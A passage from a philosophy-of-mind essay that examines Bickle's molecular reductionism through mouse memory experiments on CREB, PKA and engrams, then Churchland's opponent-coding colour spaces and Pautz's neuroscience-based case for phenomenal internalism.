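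So the second premise of Putnam's argument is probably true of some psychological capacities, but nobody has shown that it is true of all or even most of them. This counts against a completely general identity theory, though it leaves room for identities within a species or at a suitable level.

Most of this dispute has little to do with internalism, because human and octopus pain could differ physically and still depend only on what is inside each animal. The reverse of multiple realization is more relevant. The same transistor can amplify a signal in one circuit and act as a switch in another, and Endicott notes that one type of physical state may likewise realize different psychological states in different surroundings. If the relevant surroundings lie outside the head, such a psychological state can't be identical to a type of brain state, and reducing it would have to involve the environment.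 Bickle called such context dependence a "philosopher's fantasy" that rests on intuitions about Twin Earth, Putnam's imaginary planet, but said his model could accommodate it.

These cases also reveal little about what experiences are like. The image of the gas law captures how temperature varies with pressure and volume, but not how warmth feels. In the debate about pain, philosophers usually assume that an octopus and a human could feel the same thing, but have no way to check. The phenomenology is missing even in the case of colour, as Strappini and colleagues complain. The Ishihara plates test whether someone can tell the numeral from the background, and two men could both read it correctly even if the red dots looked slightly different to each of them.

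## Molecular experiments on memory in mice

Five years after *Psychoneural Reduction*, Bickle proposed a different account of how the mind reduces to the brain. He arrived at it by reading papers in molecular and cellular cognition, a field that began in the early 1990s, when neuroscientists borrowed gene-targeting techniques from developmental biology. Researchers in this field changed a single molecule in a mouse and watched what the mouse did, rather than deriving an image of one theory inside another.

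Bickle concluded that this practice was itself a kind of reduction, which he called ruthless. Bickle, De Sousa and Silva (2022) look back on how it worked in *New research tools suggest a “levels-less” image of the behaving organism*. Researchers use behavioural tests that the field accepts as measures of memory or some other mental capacity. Ideas about circuits or information processing may help them decide which molecules to look for, but once they have found the molecules, they explain the behaviour directly in terms of those molecules and the anatomy connecting neurons to muscles.

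This account avoids some awkward questions about the 1998 model, such as how closely two theories have to match, but it changes what "reduction" means. An intervention shows that one thing affects another, but not that the two are identical or that the laws about one can be derived from the laws about the other. Removing a car's fuel pump stops the car, for example, even though driving isn't a state of the fuel pump.

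### From a receptor to a gene

Bickle's main example is CREB, a protein that helps to switch genes on. The research connecting it with memory began with older experiments, reviewed by Hasker Davis and Larry Squire in 1984, in which researchers gave animals drugs, such as anisomycin, that stop cells from making protein. The animals could still learn, and could remember for a short time, but they did not form long-term memories. Neuroscientists call the conversion of a short-term memory into a lasting one consolidation. Because the drugs blocked the synthesis of all proteins, these experiments couldn't show which genes mattered.

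Bickle (2021), in *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, describes the pathway that researchers later worked out. In a mammal's neuron it goes roughly like this:

1. Another neuron releases a transmitter such as dopamine, which binds to a receptor on the cell's surface.
2. The receptor activates a protein just inside the cell, called a G protein, which switches on the enzyme adenylyl cyclase.
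3. The enzyme turns ATP, the cell's usual energy carrier, into cyclic AMP (cAMP), a small molecule that carries the signal onward.
4. cAMP binds to protein kinase A (PKA). A resting PKA molecule has regulatory parts that keep its catalytic parts inactive. When cAMP binds to the regulatory parts, they fall away.
5. The freed catalytic parts act through other enzymes, which attach a phosphate group to CREB in the cell's nucleus.
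6. CREB binds to short stretches of DNA next to certain genes and starts transcription, the copying of a gene into messenger RNA. The cell then uses the RNA to make new protein.

Some of the listed steps are uncertain. At least three other pathways can activate CREB. The title of one study in mice, *Serine 133 phosphorylation is not required for hippocampal CREB-mediated transcription and behavior*, contradicts the usual version of step 5, in which a phosphate at serine 133 turns CREB on. The role of the new proteins is also unclear. Synapses, the connections between neurons, can strengthen when the receiving cell moves more receptors for the transmitter glutamate into them, but in 2021 Bickle knew of no evidence that this movement depends on CREB.

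The first sign that CREB mattered for memory came from the sea slug *Aplysia*. In 1990 Pramod Dash and others in Eric Kandel's laboratory injected its sensory neurons with short pieces of DNA containing the sequence that CREB binds to. The slug's CREB-like proteins bound to these pieces instead of to the genes. Serotonin, which normally strengthens the connections from these neurons to motor neurons, then did so only briefly.

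### Mice without CREB

To test the idea in mammals, researchers needed mice that lacked the protein CREB. Alcino Silva had already helped to make the first "knock-out" mice for the study of memory, by disabling the gene for an enzyme. He got the CREB mice partly by luck, when Günther Schütz, a molecular biologist who had bred them to study the liver, attended a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor, where Silva had just set up a laboratory.

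Bourtchuladze, Frenguelli and colleagues (1994), in *Deficient long-term memory in mice with a targeted mutation*, tested these mice, which lacked the two main forms of CREB. The tests included fear conditioning, in which a mouse receives a mild electric shock and later freezes if it remembers what came with the shock, and the water maze, in which a mouse has to learn the position of a hidden platform in a pool. Memory was normal 30 to 60 minutes after training, but long-term memory was severely deficient.

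The researchers also looked at long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after a burst of stimulation. Many neuroscientists think memory depends on something like it. In slices of the mutants' hippocampus, a brain region needed for memory of places, LTP had vanished 90 minutes after the burst.

The result is convincing because the mutants' short-term memory was normal. If they had been unable to feel the shock or to swim properly, they would have done badly at every interval. Still, later work makes it hard to say that long-term memory requires CREB. In *Spaced training induces normal long-term memory in CREB mutant mice*, Kogan, Frankland and colleagues (1997) trained the same kind of mutant with 60 minutes between trials instead of one minute. The deficit disappeared in three tasks, including one in which mice learn from other mice what is good to eat.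 Kogan and colleagues concluded that CREB affects how many trials a mouse needs and how far apart the trials must be.

In *Inducible forebrain-specific ablation of the transcription factor Creb during adulthood induces anxiety*, Vogt, Inta and colleagues (2014) let mice grow up with normal CREB, then deleted its gene in the excitatory neurons of the forebrain. The mice became more anxious, but their long-term memory was as good as that of controls, both in the water maze and for a chamber where they had received a shock. The maze test included only seven mutants and eight controls. Levels of a related protein, CREM, had risen, and Vogt and colleagues suggest it may have partly compensated for the missing CREB.

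If CREM can replace CREB in consolidation, then consolidation is multiply realized at the level of single proteins and can't be identical to the CREB pathway. This is compatible with ruthless reductionism, because ruthless reductionists claim only to find causes, and a cause may have a substitute. But they would need a separate molecular explanation for each kind of mouse, even though the mice behave alike.

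### Blocking PKA

Experiments on mice without CREB can't determine which of the pathways leading to CREB matters for memory. To find out, Abel, Nguyen and colleagues (1997), in *Genetic demonstration of a role for PKA in the late phase*, interfered with step 4. They gave mice an extra gene for an altered regulatory part of PKA, which kept the enzyme's catalytic parts inactive. The gene was present in every cell, but the researchers had attached it to a control sequence that turns it on mainly in the forebrain.

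The early phase of LTP was normal in these mice, but the late phase began to fade after 40 minutes and was almost gone by 120. In the water maze, the mice found the platform about as quickly as normal mice. But when the experimenters took the platform away on day 15, the mutants spent less time searching the part of the pool where it had been.

The most informative test combined two kinds of fear conditioning. A mouse that hears a tone and then gets a shock learns to fear both the tone and the chamber. Memory of the chamber depends on the hippocampus, and memory of the tone depends on the amygdala, a region important for fear. The mutants had normal short-term memory of both. When tested later, they froze as much as normal mice at the tone but much less in the chamber. So they could feel fear, freeze and form at least one kind of long-term memory. Abel and colleagues suggested that the added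 gene may have been less active in the amygdala.

Bickle treats this experiment as directly linking a molecule to memory. Yet the explanation of why the results differed for the tone and the chamber refers to the hippocampus and the amygdala. PKA is present in both regions, so the difference would be hard to understand without some knowledge of what each region does.

### Which cells hold a memory

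A second line of research concerned why a memory is stored in some neurons rather than others. Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. The work began with an odd result in rats, which Josselyn (2010) describes in *Continuing the search for the engram*. Sheena Josselyn had used a virus to increase CREB in the lateral amygdala, and the rats' fear memory improved markedly, although the virus had infected only about 15% of the neurons there.

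Earlier recordings had shown that training with one tone activates about 25% of the neurons in this area. If extra CREB had no influence on which cells joined the engram, the proportion of cells that were both infected and recruited would be

0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375

or just under 4%. Such a small overlap seemed unlikely to improve memory so much. Josselyn and her colleagues wondered whether the cells with extra CREB were getting into the engram more often than chance would predict.

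Han, Kushner and colleagues (2007), in *Neuronal Competition and Selection during Memory Formation*, tested this in mice. They attached a gene for a green fluorescent protein to the CREB gene, so infected cells glowed. According to *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories*, the team played the tone 24 hours after training and killed the mice five minutes later. They looked for RNA from the gene Arc. Active neurons make this RNA within minutes and soon send it out of the nucleus, so a cell with Arc RNA in its nucleus had been active when the mouse heard the tone.

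Josselyn reports that in normal mice, infected cells were three times more likely than their neighbours to contain Arc RNA, and ten times more likely in mice bred to lack most of their CREB. Bickle gives the figure as three to four times. Cells that received a defective form of CREB were a twelfth as likely as their neighbours to contain Arc RNA.

The review *Catching the engram* adds that the total number of active cells did not change. This makes it possible to estimate how far the extra CREB shifted the engram. Take 100 neurons, of which 15 have extra CREB and 25 join the engram. If an ordinary cell joins with probability p and an infected cell with probability 3p, then

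85p + (15 × 3p) = 25

so p is about 0.19, and an infected cell has a 58% chance of joining. About nine of the 25 recruited cells would then be infected ones, compared with fewer than four by chance. If infected cells were four times likelier to join, the number would be about ten. The figures come from different experiments, so this is only a rough estimate, but even on the higher one most of the engram consists of cells without extra CREB.

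In *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009), Han, Josselyn and colleagues tested whether the memory depended on the CREB-rich cells. They used mice whose cells could make the diphtheria toxin receptor, which mice normally lack. A gene carried by the virus turned on production of the receptor, so a later injection of toxin killed the infected cells and spared the rest. When the researchers killed the CREB-rich cells after training, the mice stopped freezing at the tone. Killing a similar number of cells that had received a control virus had no such effect.

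Josselyn describes several further controls. The mice still showed little fear of the tone when the researchers tested them 2, 5 and 12 days later, so the memory did not seem to return. They could learn to fear the tone again after retraining, so the amygdala still worked. If the researchers added CREB after training instead of before, killing the cells did not impair the memory, presumably because it was already in other cells. In another study that Bickle reports, Yu Zhou and colleagues silenced CREB-rich cells temporarily instead of killing them. This impaired recall, but recall was normal in tests without the silencing drug.

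These results are strong evidence about where a memory is, at least within the amygdala, but weaker evidence that the memory is something molecular. The toxin removed whole cells, including their synapses. CREB had helped determine which cells the memory would depend on, but that doesn't mean the memory consisted of CREB activity.

### The mechanists' objection

The philosophers who disagree most directly with Bickle are mechanists, who think that neuroscientists explain a capacity by finding its parts and showing how they work together. William Bechtel and Carl Craver, two of the best-known mechanists, accept all the experiments and agree with Bickle that molecules help to explain memory, but they disagree with him about what the molecules are a mechanism of.

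Craver's standard example is a rat finding its way through a water maze. The rat navigates because its hippocampus forms a map of the pool. The hippocampus forms the map because its neurons undergo LTP, and the neurons undergo LTP because of what their molecules do. Each item is a mechanism of the one before it, so CREB is part of the mechanism by which a neuron changes. But Bickle is willing to call CREB a mechanism of the rat's behaviour.

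According to Bickle, Bechtel worries that people who leave out the levels between molecules and behavior give too much credit to whichever molecule they manipulate. Geneticists similarly used to announce that they had explained a trait when they found one gene for it, and later discovered that many other genes and the environment also contributed. Craver worries about relevance, because a neuron contains thousands of kinds of molecule, and researchers need some idea of what the hippocampus is doing before they can tell which of them belong to the mechanism of navigation.

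Bickle replies by pointing to what the scientists wrote. Bourtchuladze and colleagues said their results implicate CREB "in mammalian long-term memory", and Abel and colleagues said PKA plays a part in consolidating long-term memory. Neither team said that its molecule affects only neurons, which then affect circuits, which then affect memory. Bickle thinks neurons and circuits are dispensable in explaining these particular changes in behaviour, though he doesn't deny that they exist or that they are useful for explaining other things.

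The wording of the papers is weak evidence for this. A doctor can write that smoking causes heart attacks without mentioning arteries, and still think that arteries belong in the explanation. Bickle concedes that one could read the papers as the mechanists do, and that conclusions drawn from publications are open to revision.

The allocation experiments provide a better test, and they seem to favour the mechanists. Josselyn's group found that neurons with extra CREB are more excitable, meaning they fire more often in response to the same input. *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms for Trapping and Activating Emotional Memories* describes other ways of making amygdala neurons more excitable, including interfering with their potassium channels and adding an artificial receptor that responds to a drug. Both made the cells more likely to join the engram. Bickle could answer that potassium channels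 and receptors are molecules too, so each case still has a complete molecular explanation. That seems true, but the cases share excitability, which is a property of whole cells. Someone who knew only that CREB makes cells more likely to join an engram would have no reason to expect a change in potassium channels to do the same.

### An organism without levels

By 2022 Bickle had moved some way from ruthless reductionism. Bickle and colleagues praise the early experiments, but admit that researchers who manipulate one component at a time can miss others that matter. The early knock-outs were also crude because they removed a gene from every cell throughout development, which made it hard to link the missing molecule to particular circuits.

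Their example of something better is a study of memory linking by Shen and colleagues, which De Sousa and Silva had worked on. A mouse explores one chamber, A, and then a second chamber, B, five hours later. Two days after that, it gets a shock in B. When the experimenters put it back in A, where it has never been shocked, it freezes there too. It doesn't freeze in a chamber it has never seen, so the fear hasn't spread to all chambers. If seven days separate the visits to A and B, the mouse freezes only in B.

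The proposed explanation extends the work on allocation. Learning about A leaves some neurons with more active CREB, and so more excitable, for several hours. If the mouse visits B during that time, many of the same neurons join the second engram, and recalling B then tends to bring back A. Shen and colleagues investigated what ends this period and found that the receptor CCR5, which suppresses CREB signalling, becomes much more active in the engram cells between 6 and 24 hours after learning.

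They then activated CCR5 before the visit to B, either with the molecule that normally binds to it or with blue light in cells carrying a light-sensitive version, and the mice no longer linked the memories. Mice that lacked CCR5 linked them even when the visits were seven days apart. The researchers also watched more than 300 hippocampal neurons in each animal through miniature microscopes mounted on the head. In the mice without CCR5, the two groups of active cells kept overlapping for longer than normal.

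Bickle and colleagues think such experiments make the old argument about reduction unnecessary. Researchers can now change a molecule and observe cells, circuits and behaviour in the same study. They suggest picturing molecules inside cells, cells inside circuits and circuits inside the animal, rather than molecules at the bottom and the animal at the top. Because all of these interact in one system, nothing has to cause anything "across levels".

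They illustrate this with an imaginary experiment. Suppose researchers delete CCR5, which should help a mouse link memories, but also quieten some of its neurons so that the two engrams can't overlap. The mouse would presumably fail to link the memories. On the new picture, this is ordinary causation between parts of a mouse. Philosophers who believe in levels might instead see a cellular cause overriding a molecular one, and worry about how higher levels can act on lower ones.

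This may well resolve the puzzle about downward causation. It doesn't settle the dispute with the mechanists, which was about what an explanation has to mention, and the imaginary experiment suggests that it has to mention the overlap. With the receptor gone in both cases, the mouse links its memories if the engrams overlap and not otherwise. Overlap is a fact about groups of cells, so Craver and Bechtel could give up the word "level" and keep their main point.

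### Reductionist methods without reductionist explanations

Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, propose a compromise that distinguishes three claims. Methodological reductionists hold that intervening on small parts is a good way to learn about causes. Explanatory reductionists hold that the small parts alone will eventually explain memory. Metaphysical reductionists hold that larger things have no properties beyond those of their parts. Mace and colleagues defend the first claim, think the second is premature and probably false, and mostly do not address the third.

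Their best evidence against the second claim is that such methods have produced several rival accounts of the engram. On one account, a memory is a pattern of strong and weak synapses. This fits the work on LTP, but other researchers have revived fear memories in rodents after chemically reversing the strengthening of the relevant synapses. On another account, the memory is stored in molecules inside the cell, such as RNA. There is evidence that RNA can carry simple memories from one sea slug to another, though nobody has a well-tested explanation of how a neuron would read memories stored this way. A third account places the memory in a group of neurons and perhaps in the connections among them. Researchers can make a mouse freeze by reactivating the neurons that were active during learning, but this doesn't show what has changed in those cells.

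Mace and colleagues propose to define an engram as a recurring causal pattern that links a learning event to later behaviour. Different structures could produce this pattern in different animals, or in one animal at different times, which makes engrams multiply realizable by definition. This would disappoint an identity theorist, but the proposal is about how to use the word "engram", and it doesn't show that any particular memory actually has two physical bases.

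They also doubt that more detail alone would be enough. Biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still can't explain very well how those connections produce its behaviour. A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomach of crustaceans has been similarly hard to explain. A reductionist can reply that the maps still leave out too much, such as how strongly each neuron affects the others. Mace and colleagues accept that this is possible but call it speculative. They seem right that nobody has yet explained a memory in purely molecular terms, but present failures give less support to the further claim that nobody could.

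They make a stronger point about the memory-linking study. The experimenters could choose the right cells and the right behavioural test only because other researchers had already worked out what that part of the hippocampus does. Bickle had always accepted that such knowledge helps in finding molecules. But the experimenters also needed it afterwards, to explain what the molecular changes had to do with memory.

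### What freezing measures

Every experiment described here uses behaviour to measure memory. Mace and colleagues mention "silent" engrams, which ordinary cues fail to activate but researchers can activate artificially, so a mouse that doesn't freeze may still have the memory in some form. This complicates the claim that mice without CREB fail to form long-term memories, since mice that formed the memories but couldn't retrieve them could behave the same way.

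The experiments also don't test internalism, and an externalist about content could accept every result. A test would have to keep the inside of the animal fixed and vary its surroundings or history, but the researchers changed the inside. They even relied on history to say what each memory was about, calling a group of cells the memory of a tone because the mouse had heard that tone during training.

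The gap is wider for experience. When people remember a frightening event, they may picture the place and feel some of the fear again. A freezing mouse may have a similar experience, a much simpler one, or perhaps none, and the experimenters would record the same number of seconds without movement in each case. Mace and colleagues say they are setting aside how an engram gives rise to an experience.

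The molecular pathway also doesn't seem specific to memories that come with an experience. *The molecular biology of memory*, a review of this research, compares declarative memory, which people recall consciously (such as remembering a particular bicycle ride), with procedural memory, which works without conscious recall (such as knowing how to ride). The review reports that at least some examples of both use PKA and CREB to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. Activity in this pathway therefore can't by itself be what makes remembering conscious. The review also notes that the brain stores the two kinds of memory in different areas, so the difference may depend on where the pathway is active and what those areas do. In that case a ruthless reductionist's explanation would have to include circuits as well as molecules, and would still have to show why activity in one of those circuits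 feels like remembering.

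## Colour, smell and pain: matching experience to neural activity

People can report that one smell reminds them of another or that a pain has doubled in strength. Psychophysicists have collected such judgments for more than a century, and neuroscientists can now compare them with recordings of brain activity. Two philosophers have drawn different conclusions from the comparison. Paul Churchland (2007), in *Neurophilosophy at Work*, argues that colour experiences are patterns of neural activity. Pautz (2014), in *The real trouble with phenomenal externalism*, argues that experience depends on the brain rather than on the external properties the brain tracks, but he thinks this makes experience harder to reduce.

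### Opponent coding

Colour vision begins with three types of cone in the retina. Each type responds to a broad range of wavelengths, but S cones respond best to short ones, M cones to medium ones and L cones to long ones. Cells further along the visual pathway compare the cones' signals. Some fire faster than their resting rate when the L cones respond more than the M cones, and slower when the M cones respond more. Neuroscientists call this opponent coding, because red and green have opposite effects on the same cell's firing rate.

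In the essay "Chimerical Colors", first published in 2005, Churchland uses a simple model of this kind, named after Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson. It has three types of opponent cell, whose activity runs from 0 to 100 with a resting level of 50:

Green–red = 50 + (L − M)/2

Blue–yellow = 50 + (L + M)/4 − S/2

Black–white = 50 + (L + M + S)/6 − B/2

Here L, M and S are the activity of the cones at one spot on the retina, as percentages of their maximum, and B is the brightness of the surroundings. High results mean red, yellow and white.

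Suppose the light from a ripe tomato drives the L cones to 80, the M cones to 20 and the S cones to 10, and the surroundings have a brightness of 40. The equations give 80 for green–red, 70 for blue–yellow and about 48 for black–white. We can treat these numbers as coordinates, so the tomato's colour is the point (80, 70, 48) inside a cube. This is a fairly strong red with some yellow in it, neither light nor dark. If the room gets brighter and all four inputs rise by 10, the point stays where it is, which is roughly how a tomato keeps its colour when the light changes.

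Ordinary light can produce only some of the points in the cube. These form a tilted spindle, with white at the top, black at the bottom and the strong hues around the middle. About a century earlier, the American painter Albert Munsell had arranged colours by how alike they look, and his arrangement formed a very similar solid. In the model, the spindle tilts because a strong yellow drives two types of cone fully and a strong blue only one. This puts yellow nearer to white, and yellow does look lighter than blue.

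Because the two solids match so well, Churchland proposes that seeing the tomato's red just is having a particular pattern of activity, perhaps (80, 70, 48), in the opponent cells for that part of the visual field. This follows the new wave model of reduction, with the spindle of neural activity as the image and Munsell's solid as what scientists compare it with. As with temperature, the identity is inferred from the match.

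### Colours that no surface can have

A cell that has fired fast for a long time becomes fatigued, and for a while it responds less than normal. In Churchland's example, someone stares at a red circle for twenty seconds. The signal starts at (95, 50, 50) but falls to about (55, 50, 50), a loss of 40 points in the green–red cells. When the person then looks at a grey surface, which would normally produce (50, 50, 50), the fatigued cells produce (10, 50, 50) instead, and the person sees a green circle.

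Afterimages like this were familiar, but the same subtraction can also push the signal outside the spindle, to combinations that no ordinary surface produces. Churchland called the resulting colours chimerical. The signals in the table are approximate and assume the same 40-point loss where one applies.

| Stare at | Then look at | Signal | Predicted afterimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Black | (50, 10, 0) | A blue as dark as the darkest black, which he calls "stygian" |
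| Red | White | (10, 50, 100) | A green as bright as white, which seems to glow |
| Pale blue-green | Strong orange | Towards (100, 100, 50) | An orange more orange than any surface |

One prediction is that staring at white and then looking at a strong blue should also produce stygian blue, but that it should fade differently from the stygian blue seen on black. The one seen on black should lose its blueness and stay dark, while the one seen on blue should lose its darkness and stay blue. Another prediction is that the method that works for orange should produce at most a weak "hyperbolic" red, because the signal for a strong red is already close to the wall of the cube.

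The evidence that people see these colours is thin. Churchland printed colour plates for readers to try, and reported very good results from checking 280 of the 2,809 possible combinations of colour and background for the more ordinary afterimages. He also warned that such trials don't establish the theory, and asked for proper experiments on people who don't know what to expect. His readers are not good judges of whether the stygian blue is brighter than the black around it, because he tells them that they may have to resist an initial temptation to judge that it is.

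Churchland mainly wanted to refute the claim that no physical theory could predict what an experience is like. His predictions seem to refute it in that form, since he describes colours that hardly anyone had thought of and explains how to produce them. But he describes each new colour by comparing it with familiar ones. The triple (50, 10, 0) is informative to people who know what blue and black look like, but would be much less informative to someone who had never seen blue, such as Frank Jackson's imaginary colour scientist Mary.

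### A new colour from single cones

Better evidence for a colour outside the normal range comes from an experiment that did not use afterimages. The M cones' range of wavelengths overlaps with those of the other two types, so any ordinary light that stimulates M cones also stimulates L or S cones. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, avoided this problem by aiming a laser at individual cells. They first mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each subject's retina by type. Then they tracked the eye's small movements with infrared light and fired about 100,000 tiny pulses a second, trying to hit only the M cones. The subject saw a square a little less than one degree across, to one side of the point they were looking at.

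Five people made 222 colour matches in total. Three were co-authors, who knew the purpose of the study but not which condition they were seeing. The other two worked in one of the laboratories and did not know the purpose. To make a match, subjects adjusted a second patch of light until it looked the same as the laser square. The new colour, which the team named "olo", was too saturated to match this way. Subjects had to dilute it with white before it matched even a nearly pure teal light, which is as saturated as teal normally gets. They described olo as teal, green or blue-green, and always rated its saturation 4 out of 4, whereas the teal light averaged 2.9.

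As a control, the researchers sometimes made the pulses land two cones away from their targets. The square then took on the ordinary colour of the laser. This makes it unlikely that the subjects saw olo because they expected to, although there were only five subjects and most had some connection with the project. Fong and colleagues also estimate that only a third of the light the cones captured went to the intended ones, so pure M-cone stimulation might look even more extreme than olo.

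The experiment supports the general idea that unusual signals produce unusual colours, but it does not test chimerical colours directly, because it changed the input to the opponent cells instead of tiring them. It also suggests that Churchland's equations are too simple. With M at 100 and the other two cones at 0, they give 0 for green–red and 75 for blue–yellow, which is a yellowish green, not a bluish one. However, stray light makes the comparison inexact, and Churchland offered the equations only as a first approximation. *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision* (Schmidt, Boehm and colleagues, 2019) reports that the colour people see when light hits a single cone depends on the cone's type, but varies considerably even among cones of the same type.

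Olo is a puzzle for tracking theories because no ordinary surface or light puts the visual system into this state, so it is hard to say which external property the state has the function of detecting. A tracking theorist could answer that each opponent signal tracks its own feature of the light, and that a person who sees olo misperceives the square as having an extreme combination of those features. This seems workable, but it makes part of the explanation depend on how channels are arranged inside the head.

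### What makes it a space of colours?

Churchland also used these spaces to explain content. His theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls state-space semantics, holds that a neural state's position relative to the other states in the space determines what it represents. The tomato's point represents red partly because it is near the points for orange and pink and far from those for green. Churchland describes the version in *Neurophilosophy at Work* as strictly internalist. If two brains have the same arrangement of points, their states have the same contents, even if their surroundings differ.

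In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that position alone can't make a state about colour. Three numbers can give the place of a colour, a fly in a room, or anything else that varies in three ways. We read (80, 70, 48) as a colour because Churchland labelled the axes "green–red", "blue–yellow" and "black–white". He could justify the labels by pointing out that the cells receive signals from cones, which respond to light. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the theory would then no longer be internalist. It would become a form of informational semantics, on which a state's content comes from the outside things that cause it.

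Churchland replied in 1998 that the labels don't matter because the points form a recognisable shape. He relied on computer experiments by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who trained about two dozen small neural networks to classify colours. The networks received their inputs in different codes and had different numbers of internal units, so an axis in one network needn't correspond to any axis in another. They measured the distances between each network's internal activity patterns for different colours, then compared these distances across networks. The distances largely agreed, so the networks had arranged the colours in much the same way even though their individual units didn't match.

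The philosopher Evan Tiffany noticed a gap in this reply. Laakso and Cottrell could compare the distances only because they knew which colour they had shown each network to produce each point. Churchland answers that one can match the points from the shapes alone. If two networks have each learned to sort photographs of faces into four families, each has four clusters of activity, which form the corners of a lopsided pyramid with six edges. If the six edges all differ in length and the two pyramids are identical, one fits onto the other in only one way, so someone could match the clusters without knowing anything about the families.

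This shows how two systems could have the same structure by a purely internal standard, but not why either of them is about faces. Churchland answers with an analogy to the street map stored in a car's navigation system. He says the map portrays a city because its lines are related to one another as the streets are, and that it would still do so if the car lost contact with the satellites. That seems true, but the same map would fit any other city with the same layout. If it is a map of San Diego, that is presumably because someone made it from San Diego or uses it there, and those are facts about the outside world. Churchland accepts that content in his sense doesn't automatically connect to anything outside. So he can remain an internalist, but only about part of what Fodor and Lepore meant by content.

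Churchland's equations raise a further problem specific to colour. If we swap L and M, the green–red result changes from 80 to 20 and the other two stay the same. The spindle is therefore its own mirror image, with red and green exchanged, and Churchland counts mirror images as equivalent. So in this model, relative position can't determine whether a point stands for red or for green. He thinks such perfect symmetry is very unlikely in a real brain, and he may well be right. He also says that if a surgeon reversed the connections from the L and M cones to the green–red cells, red things would look green. That makes sense if an experience is identical to the firing of certain cells at certain rates, but not if only its point's position among the others determines the experience, because in the model the operation leaves the overall shape unchanged.

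### Smell, taste, pain and loudness

In a chapter of *Consciousness Inside and Out* (edited by Brown, 2014), Pautz argues for internalism without relying on a theory of content. According to tracking theories, an experience gets its whole phenomenal character from the external property it tracks, so resemblances between experiences should reflect resemblances between those properties. Pautz finds that they often don't, and that resemblances between patterns of neural activity match resemblances between experiences much better.

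Blue looks more like purple than like green. But Pautz says in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?* that blue things, if anything, reflect light more like green things than like purple ones. Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger used brain scans to study V4, an area of the visual cortex that is important for colour, and found that similar colours evoke similar patterns of activity there. Arranged by similarity, the patterns form a circle much like the circle of hues.

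The mismatch is more striking for smell. One form of the molecule carvone smells of spearmint, while its mirror image smells of caraway. Thioterpineol smells of tropical fruit when it is weak, of grapefruit when it is stronger and foul when it is stronger still, although only its concentration changes. Pautz reports that Bettina Malnic and colleagues, studying mouse smell receptors, found that very similar molecules can activate quite different sets of receptors, as can different concentrations of one molecule.

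If similar molecules produce similar smells and similar brain activity, the activity might merely reflect the chemistry. James Howard and colleagues (2009) therefore chose substances that smelled minty, woody or of citrus, with very different molecular structures within each group. They scanned people's posterior piriform cortex, part of the brain's system for smell, and compared the activity patterns with the subjects' ratings of the smells. The more alike two substances smelled, the more alike the patterns were. Steven Youngentob and colleagues (2006) found something similar in rats, inferring which smells were alike from how often the rats confused them. According to Pautz, a 2015 study by Sébastien Crouzet and colleagues gave similar results for taste.

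For pain, the comparison is about strength. People's ratings of pain from heat rise much faster than the temperature, following a power law with an exponent of about 3.2. If we count from a skin temperature of 35 °C, going from 47 °C to 50 °C raises the heat by a quarter, from 12 degrees to 15. The rating should then go up by a factor of

(15/12)^3.2 ≈ 2.0

and Pautz reports that it does roughly double. He compares this with recordings by Daniel Kenshalo and colleagues (2000) from single neurons in the part of monkeys' cortex that deals with touch and pain. The firing of these neurons also about doubled between 47 °C and 50 °C.

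Robert Coghill and colleagues (1999) made the comparison within human subjects. Several brain areas became more active in proportion to the pain that people reported. In the medial thalamus, for example, blood flow rose by 0.5 units for each extra point on the rating scale. People gave a stimulus of 50 °C an average rating of 15.6, so blood flow should have risen 0.5 × 15.6 = 7.8 units above its resting level. The measured rise was 7.07. Pautz presents such results as evidence about the firing rates of neurons, but blood flow is only an indirect sign of firing. The slope also came from the same study, so the agreement shows that a straight line fits the data well but doesn't confirm a new prediction.

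By contrast, a sound has to become far more than twice as intense to seem twice as loud. Pautz cites scans in which activity in the auditory cortex followed loudness more closely than physical intensity. He is more cautious about pitch because its neural basis is less well understood.

These findings are better evidence for internalism than the fact that experience and brain activity change together, which tracking theorists also expect. In these cases, brain activity and the stimulus have different structures, and the structure of experience seems to match that of the brain activity.

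### How externalists can respond

Externalists have answers to cases in which two people experience the same thing differently. If a vapour smells pleasant to one person and foul to another, one of them may be under an illusion or, if both are normal, the vapour may have more than one smell, with each person detecting a different one. Pautz thinks these answers have weakened earlier arguments for internalism, so he relies on imaginary cases in which two creatures track exactly the same property but process it differently in their brains. The evidence about smell and pain suggests that their experiences would differ, but a tracking theory implies that they wouldn't. The inference from this evidence seems reasonable, but it is an extrapolation, because nobody has compared two such creatures and the studies measured resemblances among the experiences of ordinary people and animals.

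An externalist could also look for an external property that fits the experience better. The risk of a burn, like pain, rises much faster than the temperature, so pain could track this risk rather than heat. Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, take a similar approach to colour. They identify colours with ways of reflecting light, and suggest that we see surfaces as having certain proportions of red, green, blue and yellow. Blue and purple surfaces are alike because both have a large share of blue. These proportions belong to the surface, but we need to know about human cones to understand why anyone would group reflectances in that way. An internalist will say that the grouping comes from the brain. Byrne and Hilbert can reply that the brain merely selects which of the surface's many real properties we see.

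The blog post *Wide Representationalism (About Qualia)* distinguishes theories on which a state's content depends only on what causes it from theories on which content also depends on the behaviour the state leads to or on processing inside the brain. It argues that Pautz refutes at most the first kind. If so, an externalist could hold that the character of a smell depends both on the chemical and on how the brain processes it.

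This reply exposes a gap in the case for phenomenal internalism. The studies suggest that processing inside the head makes a difference to experience, but phenomenal internalism also requires that nothing outside the head does. Neither these studies nor the mouse experiments kept the brain the same while changing its surroundings. Pautz argues from the first claim to the second partly by appealing to simplicity. If the brain alone determines how we experience colours and smells, the most uniform view is that it determines how we experience everything. But he acknowledges that an externalist can start from shape and generalise the other way, since the roundness we see does seem to belong to the tomato.

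Naïve realists, who think that in ordinary perception the object itself is part of the experience, reject the argument at an earlier stage. According to *In Defense of the Armchair*, empirical findings count against naïve realism only when combined with philosophical premises that naïve realists already deny. Even if that is true, the findings are still relevant, because naïve realists need to explain why smells resemble each other in ways that the chemicals don't.

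### From a match to an identity

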